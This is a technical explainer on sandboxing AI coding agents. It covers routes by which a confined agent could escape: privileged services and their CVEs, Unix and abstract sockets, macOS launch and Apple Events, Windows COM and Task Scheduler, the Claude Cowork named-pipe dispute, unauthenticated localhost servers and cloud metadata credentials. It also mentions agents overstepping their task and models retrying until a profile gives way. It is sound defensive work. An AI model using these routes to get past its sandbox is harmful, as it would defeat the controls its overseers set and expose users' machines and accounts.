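The per-user manager and the terminal servers accept commands from a sandboxed agent by design. Other services have checks that should stop the agent, but these checks have failed in several ways. Updates have fixed all the flaws below.

snapd misidentified its callers. It runs as root and takes requests through a Unix socket, so it has to find out which account each request comes from. According to Ubuntu's *Snap Socket Parsing* (2019), versions 2.28 through 2.37 parsed the caller's socket address incorrectly during this check, which let a local attacker gain administrator rights (CVE-2019-7304). Version 2.37.1 fixed the flaw by validating the address more strictly. snapd updates itself on Ubuntu, and the fix reached the stable channel 11 days before Ubuntu published the details, so most machines were probably safe by then.

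A containerd shim is a small process on the host through which containerd, the daemon beneath Docker, manages a running container. The shim identified its callers correctly, but its check was too weak. Karp (2020) explains in *CVE-2020-15257* that it accepted any caller with user ID 0, which is root's ID. Root inside a container can have the same ID, even when the container lacks most of root's powers.

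The shim listened on an abstract socket, which is visible to every process in the same network namespace. A container normally has its own network namespace, so it could not reach the socket. But a malicious container that ran as root and shared the host's network could connect to the shim and use it to start processes with elevated privileges.

containerd 1.3.9 and 1.4.3 fixed this flaw, but containers that were already running stayed vulnerable until somebody restarted them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-15257* (2020) rates it only medium, at 5.2 out of 10. For a developer who gives an agent's container the host's network to make testing easier, that score may understate the risk. containerd's maintainers strongly advise against sharing any of the host's namespaces with a container.

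The Flatpak portal trusted settings that came from inside the sandbox, which allowed a malicious application to run code outside it. The portal starts a new sandboxed process by running a command on the host, and vulnerable versions passed the application's settings to that command. The flaw (CVE-2021-21261) affected versions from 0.11.4 onward, and Flatpak fixed it in 1.8.5 and 1.10.0. McVittie (2021), who discovered the flaw, notes in *CVE-2021-21261* that the first fixes broke a build command for some users and that version 1.10.1 repaired it.

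A similar flaw turned up in the same portal five years later. *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Flatpak's advisory on it. An application could ask the portal to share a file path with the new process, and the portal did not check that the path led where it appeared to. As a result, every Flatpak application could read and write files anywhere on the host and run code there. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way, because it also took a file name from its caller and used it with the compiler's own authority.

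Flatpak 1.16.4 fixed this flaw in April 2026, and 1.16.5 followed because the fix had broken other things. Distributions can take much longer to deliver fixes to users. At the end of June, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34078* (2026) still listed the Flatpak packages in Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 as vulnerable. Turning the portal off protects against both flaws, but many applications need it to work properly.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41651* (2026) classifies another PackageKit flaw as a "time-of-check time-of-use" error, meaning that the caller could change a request between the permission check and the action. An ordinary user could install packages as root without a password, and so take over the machine. The flaw was present from version 1.0.2, released more than 12 years earlier, through 1.3.4, and version 1.3.5 fixed it.

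Deutsche Telekom researchers found the PackageKit flaw with the help of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. They directed the model to this area and checked its result by hand. They reported the flaw on April 8, and the fix came out on April 22. They kept their attack code private, but someone else published a working attack the next day. A developer who installs updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

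### How Linux can block the connection

Updates do not help with services that are designed to carry out the agent's requests, so a sandbox has to block the agent's access to them. Linux offers several ways to do this, which cover different kinds of socket.

A sandbox can hide socket files so that a process can't connect to them. Bubblewrap, for example, can give a process a view of the filesystem that leaves out chosen directories. This works well when the sandbox starts with an empty view and adds only what the agent needs. A sandbox that starts with the whole filesystem and removes known dangers is more likely to miss a socket, since sockets can be in system directories, temporary folders or the user's home folder, and a newly installed program may add another. Hiding files has no effect on abstract sockets.

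A separate network namespace blocks access to abstract sockets outside it, because a process can connect only to those in its own namespace. Socket files stay reachable if the process can see them, so a sandbox also has to hide those files. X11 servers, for example, have traditionally listened on both a socket file and an abstract socket, so blocking them takes both methods.

A system-call filter can block Unix sockets altogether. System calls are the requests a process makes to the kernel, and Linux's seccomp feature lets a sandbox reject chosen ones. A process that cannot create a Unix socket cannot connect to one, whether or not the destination socket has a file. But the filter acts when the process creates the socket, before it has named a destination, so the filter cannot allow one service and block the rest. It also breaks harmless programs that use Unix sockets to communicate with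 each other.

Landlock is a newer kernel feature that lets any process restrict itself and the processes it later starts, without needing root. At first it could not restrict connections to Unix sockets. Larabel (2024), in *Landlock Sandboxing Now Supports More Controls Around Unix Sockets*, reported that Linux 6.12 added a restriction for abstract sockets. With it, a sandboxed process can connect only to abstract sockets created inside the same sandbox or one nested within it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, notes that this rule allows no exceptions.

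Landlock gained control over socket files later, in changes merged for Linux 7.1 on April 13, 2026 (pr-tracker-bot, 2026). This control works by path, so a sandbox could allow ssh-agent's socket and refuse all others, which a system-call filter cannot do. According to Salaün's *Landlock LSM* (2026), processes in the same sandbox can always connect to each other's sockets, so a test suite that starts its own server should keep working.

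Many machines will not have this protection for years because they run older kernels. Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and apply as many as they can. This is sensible for most software, since some protection is better than none, but the same sandbox can then block the Docker socket on one laptop and leave it open on another without showing an error.

A deputy can also be a program that the confined process starts itself, such as `sudo`, which runs as root no matter which user starts it. Landlock therefore requires an ordinary process to give up the ability to gain privileges in this way before it can restrict itself. Salaün warns that such programs could otherwise become confused deputies, because they would run with high privileges under restrictions they were not designed for.

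All these methods control new connections. They don't limit what a program may ask of a service once it has connected. If the agent's harness already has a connection to a service and passes it to a command it starts, the command can generally use it.

### Claude Code's socket filter

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux combines some of these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands run in a separate network namespace, which should prevent them from reaching the host's abstract sockets. But many socket files are visible by default, and only the system-call filter blocks connections to them.

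The sandbox starts even when this optional filter is missing. If only the filter is missing, Claude Code's sandbox panel adds a tab about it, which a user could easily ignore, whereas if bubblewrap is missing, the panel shows only the list of missing components until the user installs it. Without the filter, the sandbox still restricts file and internet access, but a sandboxed command may be able to reach the per-user manager or the Docker socket.

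On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2). When a program there launches a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can use that socket to start Windows programs, which run outside the Linux sandbox.

Claude Code has one setting that allows individual Unix sockets and another that allows all of them. Anthropic warns that allowing individual sockets "can inadvertently grant access to system services" and so defeat the sandbox. Apache Magpie's guide notes that the individual setting works only on macOS. A Linux user who needs one socket therefore has to remove the filter's protection from all of them. The same step is required on WSL2 to launch even one Windows program.

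A project's settings files can also affect the sandbox, which is a risk when the project comes from a stranger. If an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory, Claude Code ignores any socket permissions in those files, and the administrator or the developer has to allow each socket instead.

### What blocking sockets costs

According to Apache Magpie's guide, signed commits fail when the filter is on because Git cannot reach gpg-agent, which holds the signing key. Signing still failed after the maintainers gave the sandbox read and write access to the directories containing gpg-agent's files and sockets, because the filter blocks the socket before the kernel checks any path.

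The error messages rarely include any reference to the sandbox. A developer might see a message that the key agent is not running or that a server has refused permission, and could spend a long time looking for a fault in the keys. Magpie has a catalog of these messages and a tool that recognizes them and reports the real cause.

Magpie suggests running the signing command outside the sandbox, or outside the agent's session entirely. Running it outside the sandbox is risky because Git can run a project's automatic checks before each commit. Magpie warns against running those checks outside the sandbox, since they execute code from the project folder, which the agent can edit. A developer who only meant to let the agent sign a commit could therefore run the agent's code with full access to the machine.

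The other option on Linux is to allow all Unix sockets and hide the dangerous ones with file rules. Magpie recommends allowing all sockets only together with such rules. This makes the key agent available again, but the sandbox then depends on the rules covering every dangerous socket.

Using Git with a remote server raises a similar problem. According to Anthropic, Git can connect over SSH from inside the sandbox on Linux if the user allows the server. But the sandbox may block ssh-agent, and then Git has to read the private key from a file. Giving the agent access to that file is riskier than giving it access to ssh-agent, because the agent can copy the key, and a key without a passphrase works from any other machine. It is safer to block both and push the finished work from an ordinary terminal, which also lets the developer read it first.

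## How do macOS and Windows let a confined program start work outside its sandbox?

A confined program on a Mac can run code outside its sandbox if it can get a system service to start another program, because the new program does not inherit the requester's restrictions. Windows also has services that start programs on request, but whether the new program runs outside the sandbox depends on whose rights the service gives it.

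In *How are child processes sandboxed?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Thomas described writing a sandboxed app that ran a script and opened another application. The sandbox covered the script but not the other application. A reply explained that macOS had launched that application as if the user had double-clicked it, so it was not a child of the first. An Apple engineer added that an app switches to its own sandbox when it runs, while programs that are not apps always inherit their parent's.

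Launch Services is the part of macOS that opens applications and documents. Apps from outside Apple's App Store do not need a sandbox, and an unsandboxed app runs with the user's normal access. A confined agent that can open apps through Launch Services may therefore be able to start a program with far more access than its own, even one the agent wrote.

### launchd, Mach and XPC

launchd is the first program that macOS starts, and like systemd on Linux it starts and supervises the others. Apple's *XPC* describes three types of background service that launchd manages.

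| Type of service | Whose rights it has | How many run |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Launch agent | The logged-in user's | One for each logged-in user |
| Launch daemon | Root's | One for the whole system |
| XPC service | Usually the user's, within a sandbox of its own | One for each client, ending when the client exits |

According to the manual page *launchd(8)*, a user's environment on a Mac includes features that a program cannot acquire just by switching accounts, and only launchd can start a process with the user's complete identity. A confined program that could install a launch agent would therefore gain a process with everything the user's own programs have.

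Most of these services take requests through Mach, the part of the macOS kernel that passes messages between processes, so blocking Unix sockets does not block them. A service registers a name with launchd, and a client looks up that name to get the right to send messages to the service. XPC is a more convenient interface built on the same system. Seatbelt can restrict which names a process may look up, so a sandbox can allow access to one service and block access to another. Rules about file paths do not affect these names or Linux's abstract sockets.

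Apple had a security reason for giving services their own sandboxes. Apple's *Creating XPC Services* suggests dividing an app into parts, each with a stricter sandbox than the whole app would need. For example, a video player could decode files in a service that has no network access. Ordinary child processes cannot provide this separation because they share their parent's sandbox. But an app can use a service to do something the app itself is not allowed to do, and then safety depends on how narrowly the service defines the job.

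### What the automation prompt covers

Apple Events are messages that one application sends to another to request an action, such as moving a file or creating a calendar entry. People often send them with AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. The receiving application acts with its own access, so a confined program can use it to do things that the program's own sandbox blocks.

macOS asks the user for consent before it lets one application control another. Apple's *Mac User Guide* explains that the user can allow or refuse the request in a dialog and change the answer later in the Privacy & Security settings.

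The user's answer to the prompt applies to a pair of applications, not to a particular command. According to Scripting OS X's *Avoiding AppleScript Security and Privacy Requests* (2020), the prompt does not return once the user has approved or rejected a given sender and receiver. A user who approves a harmless request therefore also approves later requests between the same two applications, which may do something quite different. Administrators can approve pairs in advance on the Macs they manage, and the user then never sees a prompt.

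The prompt may also name a different program from the one that made the request. macOS attributes the request to the "responsible" process, which for a command-line program is often the terminal. Qt's *The curious case of the responsible process* shows this with an app that requests access to the user's calendar. When the developer starts the app from iTerm, the dialog names iTerm instead. Once the user grants access, the terminal's child processes inherit it. If Alice let her terminal control the Finder for a script last year, an agent she starts there today can probably control the Finder without a new prompt, unless its sandbox blocks Apple Events.

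A flaw can sometimes let a program avoid the prompt. NVD's *CVE-2024-23245* describes how third-party shortcuts (small automated routines) could use an old Automator action to send events to apps without consent. Apple fixed this by adding another prompt in macOS Sonoma 14.4, Ventura 13.6.5 and Monterey 12.7.4.

Launching an application is a bigger gap because it needs no consent. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from sending Apple Events by default. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing Apple Events "removes code-execution isolation" and lets those commands start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. macOS asks for consent only when a command tries to control an application that is already running.

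The block also stops harmless work, such as logging in to an online service through the browser. Developers can lift it in their own settings, but Claude Code ignores any project setting that would lift it, which protects someone who has just downloaded a stranger's code. Developers can instead let only the command that opens files and apps run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code then applies its usual permission rules to each use. Anthropic points out that this command can open any file or app, including one that Claude wrote. Developers therefore have to know what the file does, not just recognize the command.

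### Allow by default or deny by default

A Seatbelt profile is the list of rules that macOS applies to a sandboxed process, along with a default that either allows or denies everything the rules don't mention. An allow-by-default profile therefore permits anything that its author did not think to prohibit.

A missing rule in a deny-by-default profile stops a tool from working, and somebody complains, but a missing rule in an allow-by-default profile can go unnoticed until an attacker or a researcher finds it. A macOS update can also create a gap in an allow-by-default profile by adding a service that the existing rules don't block. Linux developers faced the same choice with the D-Bus system bus and switched from allowing requests by default to refusing them.

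Deny-by-default profiles are harder to write for a coding agent than for most programs, because nobody knows in advance which compilers, package managers and test tools it will run. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, an Apple engineer says that Apple does not support custom sandboxes and has never publicly documented the profile format. Developers whose products depend on Seatbelt therefore have to work out partly by trial and error which permissions a tool needs, and they are using an interface that Apple has deprecated.

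A sandbox can also combine the two defaults, as Claude Code's does by allowing most reading but refusing most writing. Anthropic says that on a Mac, some clipboard tools can still fail to reach the system clipboard, and several popular command-line programs may fail to verify secure connections under Seatbelt. One suggested remedy for the command-line programs is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and stored logins. A strict default loses much of its value if users regularly handle its failures this way.

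### Google Antigravity and Docker's inference server

Antigravity is Google's code editor built around AI agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), by researchers at the security company Pillar, reports that Antigravity's Seatbelt profile allowed any action it did not specifically block. The researchers call such a profile "always one entry short", and report that this one failed to block macOS features that could start code outside the sandbox.

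They argue that agents make the problem worse because a language model can try another approach when one fails. That seems right, although it applies to any boundary. A model that keeps trying is more likely to get past an allow-by-default profile because such a profile leaves more open.

Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it. According to Cohen and colleagues, Google judged the problem hard to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a code repository containing a prompt injection. The researchers list fixes for the flaws they found in Cursor and Codex, but for Antigravity they mention only the downgrade.

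Google's reasoning is fair as an estimate of how likely an attack is, since the attacker does depend on the user trusting the repository. But developers routinely trust repositories. They may download several unfamiliar projects in a week and cannot read every file first, and a sandbox is most useful when that trust is misplaced. The estimate also leaves out agents that overstep their task with no attacker involved. Pillar sells software that monitors agents on company computers, so it has an interest in making such findings look serious, but a block list is weak whether or not Pillar's account is accurate.

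Docker Desktop had a similar problem in Model Runner, its component for AI models. On a Mac, Model Runner's inference server runs in a sandbox. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (ZDI-26-451, 2026) reports that the sandbox profile permitted too much, so code already running in the sandbox could run code on the Mac as the current user. Nitesh Surana of TrendAI Research found the flaw, and Zero Day Initiative reported it to Docker on February 25, 2026. Docker had issued an update by the time the advisory came out on July 23.

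A deny-by-default profile would not have protected Antigravity's users if it had allowed the same launch features. The exceptions still need as much care as a block list, and an exception for a powerful service can let a program bypass the rest of the profile. Cohen and colleagues, for example, also reached Docker's daemon from Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Denying by default helps because somebody has to add each exception, which leaves a list to review.

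### How Windows decides whose rights apply

Windows gives each process an access token, a record of its user account, its groups and any restrictions on it. A process normally passes a copy of its token to each program it starts. A sandbox can give a process a more restricted token, so that Windows stops it from opening files that the user could open. A service has its own token, which often grants much more access, and several parts of Windows can let a caller use that access.

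Programs often send requests to Windows services through named pipes, much as they use Unix sockets on Linux. Each pipe has an access list that determines which accounts may connect. A service can also "impersonate" its caller by temporarily using the caller's token, so that Windows checks the request against the caller's rights. This resembles Tymshare's first repair of Hardy's compiler, which let the program choose between its own authority and the user's. Impersonation works only if the service's developers remember to use it for every sensitive action.

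The Service Control Manager starts Windows services and runs many of them under the Local System account, which is roughly as powerful as root. Ordinary users cannot create services, so an agent in an ordinary account normally can't use the manager to run a program of its choice. It may still be able to start an existing service if that service's permissions allow it. An agent started from an administrator's terminal has much wider access, unless its sandbox removes that access.

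The Component Object Model (COM) lets one Windows program use another's functions, for example to have a spreadsheet application fill in a table. If the other program is not running, Windows starts it. That program's COM settings determine whether it runs with the caller's access token, as the logged-in user or under a service account. It keeps the caller's restrictions if it runs with the caller's token, but running as the logged-in user can let a confined caller regain access that its sandbox blocks.

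The Windows Task Scheduler starts programs at a set time or after a certain event. Users can generally create tasks that run under their own accounts, but tasks with greater rights require an administrator. For a confined program, the scheduler is the closest Windows equivalent of systemd's per-user manager, because the caller chooses what to run. The task may start hours after the agent's session has ended, when the developer is no longer watching.

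A Windows sandbox has to block these routes or make sure that a deputy applies the caller's restrictions. AppContainer, which Windows uses to confine apps from its store, blocks access to pipes and other system objects by default, except where their access lists allow such apps. This suits apps designed for it, but ordinary developer tools open files and contact services all over the machine, so many would fail inside AppContainer.

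Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only inside WSL2. On native Windows, shell commands run with the user's access, and Claude Code does not start if an administrator's settings require a sandbox.

### Why a Linux sandbox on Windows has to block a socket

WSL2 runs Linux in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but Microsoft designed it to make Linux and Windows work together rather than to keep them apart. The user's Windows drives normally appear as folders in Linux, and a developer can start a Windows program from the Linux command line.

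When a command in WSL2 asks to start a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket, and the new program runs with the Windows user's rights. Bubblewrap can hide the Windows drives from a sandboxed command or make them read-only, but these restrictions don't apply to the Windows program because it opens the drives through Windows.

Claude Code's optional system-call filter is one way to block the socket. WSL2 also has a setting that stops a Linux distribution from starting any Windows programs. Someone who uses the distribution only to run an agent loses little by blocking these launches, and the setting doesn't depend on the agent's sandbox.

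### The dispute over Claude Cowork's named pipe

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. In sessions on the user's computer, it runs Claude's commands in a Linux virtual machine. On Windows, a background service manages that machine and accepts requests through a named pipe.

SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes weaknesses that the security company Armadin found in this service. The service accepts only programs signed by Anthropic, but Armadin passed this check by running its own code inside a genuine Anthropic program. The service then forwarded some of the caller's settings without checking them, which let Armadin run commands as root in the virtual machine and turn off the filter that limits the machine's internet access. Armadin tested the attack on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows.

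The signature check failed because a signature shows who made a program, but not whose code is running inside it or who is directing it. A check on the user's account fails for much the same reason.

The attack starts on Windows and ends in the virtual machine, so the "sandbox escape" in the headline is an escape from restrictions inside the virtual machine. SiliconANGLE does not report that code in the virtual machine gained control of Windows. Armadin told Anthropic about the weaknesses on March 20, 2026. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses did not qualify as a security issue because an attacker must already be able to run code on the computer.

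The reply is convincing for Cowork's own shell commands. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that these run inside the virtual machine, so they do not start on the Windows side, where the pipe is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside its kernel and would survive even if the agent became root. But the program that manages the conversation runs on Windows, and so do local MCP servers. If a prompt injection got one of those servers to run an attacker's code, that code would already be on the Windows side.

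Other coding agents on the same computer routinely meet Anthropic's condition, because they run code on the machine. An attacker may only need to place text where such an agent will read it. An agent without a sandbox would gain little access from the pipe, because it can already open the user's files and use the internet. But it could hide its activity in the virtual machine, where Anthropic confirms that security software on the host cannot inspect it. Armadin raised the same concern about putting virtual machines on office computers.

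The reply is weakest for an agent in a Windows sandbox, because it assumes that code on the computer already has the user's permissions, which a sandbox is meant to prevent. If the sandbox blocked the internet but left the pipe open, the agent could use the service to get a connection it was not supposed to have. The agent would also have to get its code into Anthropic's signed program, which a good sandbox might prevent. SiliconANGLE describes no test of this case, so the risk is plausible but undemonstrated.

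A flaw in Cowork on the Mac received a CVE number even though exploiting it also requires the ability to run code locally. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) explains that Cowork started its virtual machine without checking whether the disk image had been altered. Code running as the user could change the image, and its changes would then run at every later start, with access to the folders that the user had shared with the machine. Rapid7 advises upgrading Claude Desktop beyond version 1.2278.0. This flaw may have been treated differently because it gave an attacker lasting access, but its CVE shows that a flaw can count as a vulnerability even if an attacker must already be able to run local code.

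Anthropic's engineering advice is also stricter than its reply to Armadin. In its account of how it contains Claude, the company tells developers to treat local listeners like requests from the internet and not to trust them "just because they feel local". The advice came from flaws in which Claude Code ran a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. A named pipe that accepts commands for a virtual machine seems to deserve the same caution.

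Fewer people now depend on the service. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud since October 6, 2026, although users can finish older tasks on their own computers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still explains how to restart the service on Windows. Armadin recommends that organizations with no need for Cowork uninstall Claude Desktop, which removes the service.

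Anthropic suggests Claude Code to people who want new tasks to stay on their own computers. If they run it on Windows outside WSL2, they give up a virtual machine, and Claude Code's shell commands run without a sandbox.

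## Why are unauthenticated services on localhost and cloud metadata addresses a risk?

Many developer tools take requests over a network connection, even from programs on the same computer. They listen on localhost, the name every computer uses for itself, usually at the address 127.0.0.1. Traffic to this address never leaves the machine. Each service has its own numbered port, so a test web server, a database and a debugger can all listen on localhost at once.

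Many of these services require no password. Their developers reasoned that other machines cannot connect, so any caller must be a program the user chose to run. A localhost port is normally open to every account on the machine, unlike most Unix sockets.

Treating every caller that can reach localhost as trusted is unsafe when one of those callers is a sandboxed agent, just as checking only the caller's account is. It is also unsafe because a web page from an untrusted site can make the user's browser send requests to localhost.

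### What these services do for a caller

| What the caller gains | Typical services | How this defeats a sandbox |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Running code | Debuggers, notebook servers, browser debugging ports, some tool servers for agents | The code runs outside the sandbox with the service's rights |
| Changing data | Databases, admin consoles | The service changes files that the sandbox closed to the caller |
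| Credentials | Cloud metadata services | The caller can act on other machines and services in a cloud account |

A debugger lets a developer pause and change a program, and usually run new code inside it. A notebook server, such as Jupyter, runs code that the user types into a web page. Jupyter normally requires a token or password, but users can turn this off. A browser debugging port lets a test tool control the browser. If the user is logged in to websites in that browser, a program that connects to the port may be able to act on those sites as the user.

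Some database servers can also run programs for a client that has administrator rights. Developers often leave the administrator account on a test database without a password, so a service that seems to offer only data may run code as well.

### MCP Inspector and the Claude Code extensions

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, has a browser interface and a companion program on the same machine that starts the servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests to the companion program, so an unauthorized caller could use it to run commands. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

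The Inspector now creates a new secret token at each launch and requires it for requests that could start a process. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes two further checks, one on a request's origin (the website whose page sent it) and one on the name the browser used to reach the server. The second protects against DNS rebinding, in which a malicious site switches its domain name to point to the user's machine, so the browser treats the local server as part of the site.

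The Inspector also does not listen on all of a machine's network connections unless the user explicitly permits it. Users can turn off the token, but no setting turns off the origin check, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

The Claude Code extensions for code editors had a different fault. They ran a local server that gave out information about what the user had open, and it did not check the origin of clients connecting through a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies, but this rule does not cover WebSockets, so the server has to check the origin itself.

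NVD's *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* explains that a malicious web page could read any file through Anthropic's extension for VS Code and editors based on it. The page could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, it could get only limited information, such as which files were open and what text the user had selected. The flaw affected versions 0.2.116 through 1.0.23 of the VS Code extension and 0.1.1 through 0.1.8 of the JetBrains plugin. Anthropic released a patch on June 13, 2025.

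Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) calls the flaw critical and emphasizes that attackers could run commands, but NVD's record lists a score of 8.8, or high. The lower rating seems fairer because a lot had to go right for an attacker to run code. Still, reading files was serious by itself, since a developer's files often include private keys.

### The same mistakes in 2026

OpenCode, a coding agent, automatically started a local web server without authentication. NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026) states that "any local process", or any website, could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges. Another agent whose process sandbox left localhost open could therefore have used OpenCode to run commands outside the sandbox. Version 1.0.216 fixed the flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

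Cline, another coding agent, had the WebSocket problem twice. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) covers its Kanban server up to version 2.13.0, which had no patch when the record was published. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) covers a separate dashboard, which accepted connections without a secret when it listened only on localhost and the user had not set one. A malicious website could change the agent's tool settings and trigger commands. Cline fixed the dashboard in version 3.0.30.

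OpenYak, a desktop program for running agents, had a local server that checked neither the caller's identity nor the origin of requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46409* (2026) reports that, in versions before 1.1.3, a web page could use this server to run commands on the host. Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors, had a terminal service that required no authentication and sat behind an origin check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10054* (2026) reports that the check accepted every origin by default because the list of allowed hosts was empty.

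Giving a sandbox its own localhost does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent's own product may run a service there. NVD's *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's Cloud Agents, which run in containers on Cursor's servers. A malicious page that the agent opened in its browser could reach an unauthenticated service in the same container and run code. That code could read the session's credentials and GitHub access tokens, but it stayed inside the cloud sandbox, so this was not an escape. Cursor fixed the flaw on March 31, 2026, by requiring authentication.

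Editor extensions unrelated to AI can open local services too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular Software Development App Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes four flaws that OX Security found in popular extensions, including one that let an attacker collect files through localhost. OX Security said three remained unpatched.

### Why an origin check does not stop an agent

An origin check works against web pages because the browser sets the origin and the page cannot change it. A program running on the machine writes its own requests and can set any origin. Several of the fixes above were designed to stop malicious websites, so they may do nothing to stop a sandboxed agent.

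Requiring a token is safer than no authentication, provided the agent cannot obtain the token. MCP Inspector includes its token in the web page it serves so that the browser still works after a reload. A local program that can load the page may therefore get the token too. An agent can also get a token stored in a file if the sandbox lets it read that file. The sandbox therefore has to block connections to the service unless the service keeps its token where the agent cannot read it.

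### Cloud metadata services

An agent on a rented cloud server may be able to reach a local service that gives out credentials. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides one to each virtual machine at 169.254.169.254, and Google and Microsoft have similar services. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that the address is valid only from the machine itself. The service returns facts about the machine, such as its network settings, along with any "user data" that an administrator supplied. User data is often a setup script, and it may contain passwords if the administrator carelessly included them.

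Administrators can also attach a role, which is a set of permissions in the company's cloud account, to the machine. Software on the machine can then use other cloud services, such as file storage, without a stored password. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the software gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, and these also work from outside the machine.

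A caller who can reach the metadata service can therefore do whatever the role permits anywhere in the account. If the role can read every storage folder, so can the caller, and if the role has administrator permissions, the caller controls the account. Rebuilding the machine does not undo any changes the caller made to other machines or to the account itself.

AWS introduced session-based requests in 2019 to make its metadata service harder to misuse. A program must first request a secret token and then include it in each later request. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that misconfigured web firewalls rarely pass on the type of request used to get the token. The change is mainly aimed at intermediaries that an outsider tricks into contacting the metadata service. A web application that fetches any address a visitor enters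 is one such "confused deputy". An agent's web-fetching tool could be another, and session-based requests would block it if it can only fetch ordinary pages.

Requiring a session token for the AWS metadata service does not stop an agent that can run shell commands. AWS designed the system so that software on the machine can get the token without an administrator supplying it, and that includes commands the agent runs.

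By default, the metadata service's reply containing the token can make only one network hop. Reaching a container usually takes another, so software in a container may get no reply. AWS suggests allowing two hops when this causes problems, and AWS's *IMDSv2* describes two as the default on Amazon Linux 2023. The extra hop can let an agent in a container get the token, just as it can for any other program there.

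Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) warns that containers in Amazon's container service can by default obtain the role of the virtual machine they share. It quotes AWS's warning that containers may also be able to get the credentials of other containers on the machine. AWS recommends blocking containers from the metadata service.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. They do little against an agent that can still reach the metadata service, because AWS replaces the credentials automatically and the agent can request the new ones. Narrowing the role's permissions helps in both cases, because a role that can only write to one storage folder can't be used for anything else.

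An administrator can also block the service. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes a setting that turns it off for a whole machine, which is the simplest choice if nothing there needs a role. If something does, AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests firewall rules on the machine that admit only chosen user accounts. AWS prefers these to rules that block particular accounts, because newly installed software then has no access unless someone grants it. These rules only work against the agent if it has its own account.

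Anthropic recommends giving a cloud agent minimal permissions and using the cloud provider's firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to a proxy. On AWS, those firewall rules do not filter requests to the metadata service, so these requests need to be blocked separately.

### Localhost on Linux and macOS

Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct connections to servers on the user's machine by default, but developers often need such connections. For example, a test suite may have to use a database that is already running. Anthropic describes different options for Linux and macOS.

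On Linux, each sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace, so it has its own localhost. A command can start a web server and connect to it, but it cannot connect directly to a debugger or database running on the host. No setting changes this, so a developer whose tests need the host's database has to run the test command outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits.

On macOS, sandboxed commands share the machine's localhost, but Seatbelt blocks their connections to it. One setting lifts the block for every local port. Anthropic warns that a service without authentication, "such as a debugger, can then act for the command outside the sandbox". The setting also lets sandboxed commands accept connections, in some cases from other machines.

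The Linux option removes every limit from one command, while the macOS setting keeps the file rules but opens localhost to all sandboxed commands. Neither limits a database client to the one port it needs. The Linux option is easier to contain if the developer reviews the command each time, but the agent may be able to edit the test script that the command runs.

### Why a domain allowlist does not settle local access

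Sandboxed commands in Claude Code reach the internet through a proxy, which checks each domain name against a list of allowed domains. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so its localhost is the host's, even on Linux, where sandboxed commands have their own localhost. If the user adds localhost to the list, a sandboxed command can reach every port on the host's localhost through the proxy.

Names other than `localhost` can also lead to the user's machine, because whoever controls a domain decides which address it points to. Developers use this to give a local test site a name like `myapp.test`. An attacker who controls an allowed domain could point it at the user's machine or the metadata service. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name pointed to. It now looks up the address first and refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses,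 including the metadata service's.

Anthropic lists several exceptions:

- The name localhost, and any name ending in `.localhost`, may still lead to the user's machine.
- Names that lead to private network addresses, such as a company's internal websites, still work.
- The user can allow a refused address by adding it to the list. If the entry has no port number, it opens every service at that address.
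- The check covers only names. When a command asks for a numeric address, the list and the user's permission mode decide.
- If a company's own proxy handles the connection, Claude Code skips the check because that proxy looks up the name.
- If the user replaces Claude Code's proxy with another one, the check and the list no longer apply to traffic sent through the replacement.

The exception for numeric addresses matters most on cloud servers, because programs normally contact the metadata service by its numeric address. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code's proxy allows destinations outside the allowed list unless the user or an administrator has made that list strict. Someone who runs an agent unattended in this mode could therefore give it access to the metadata service without explicitly allowing it. Adding the service's address to the list of denied destinations blocks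 it in every mode.

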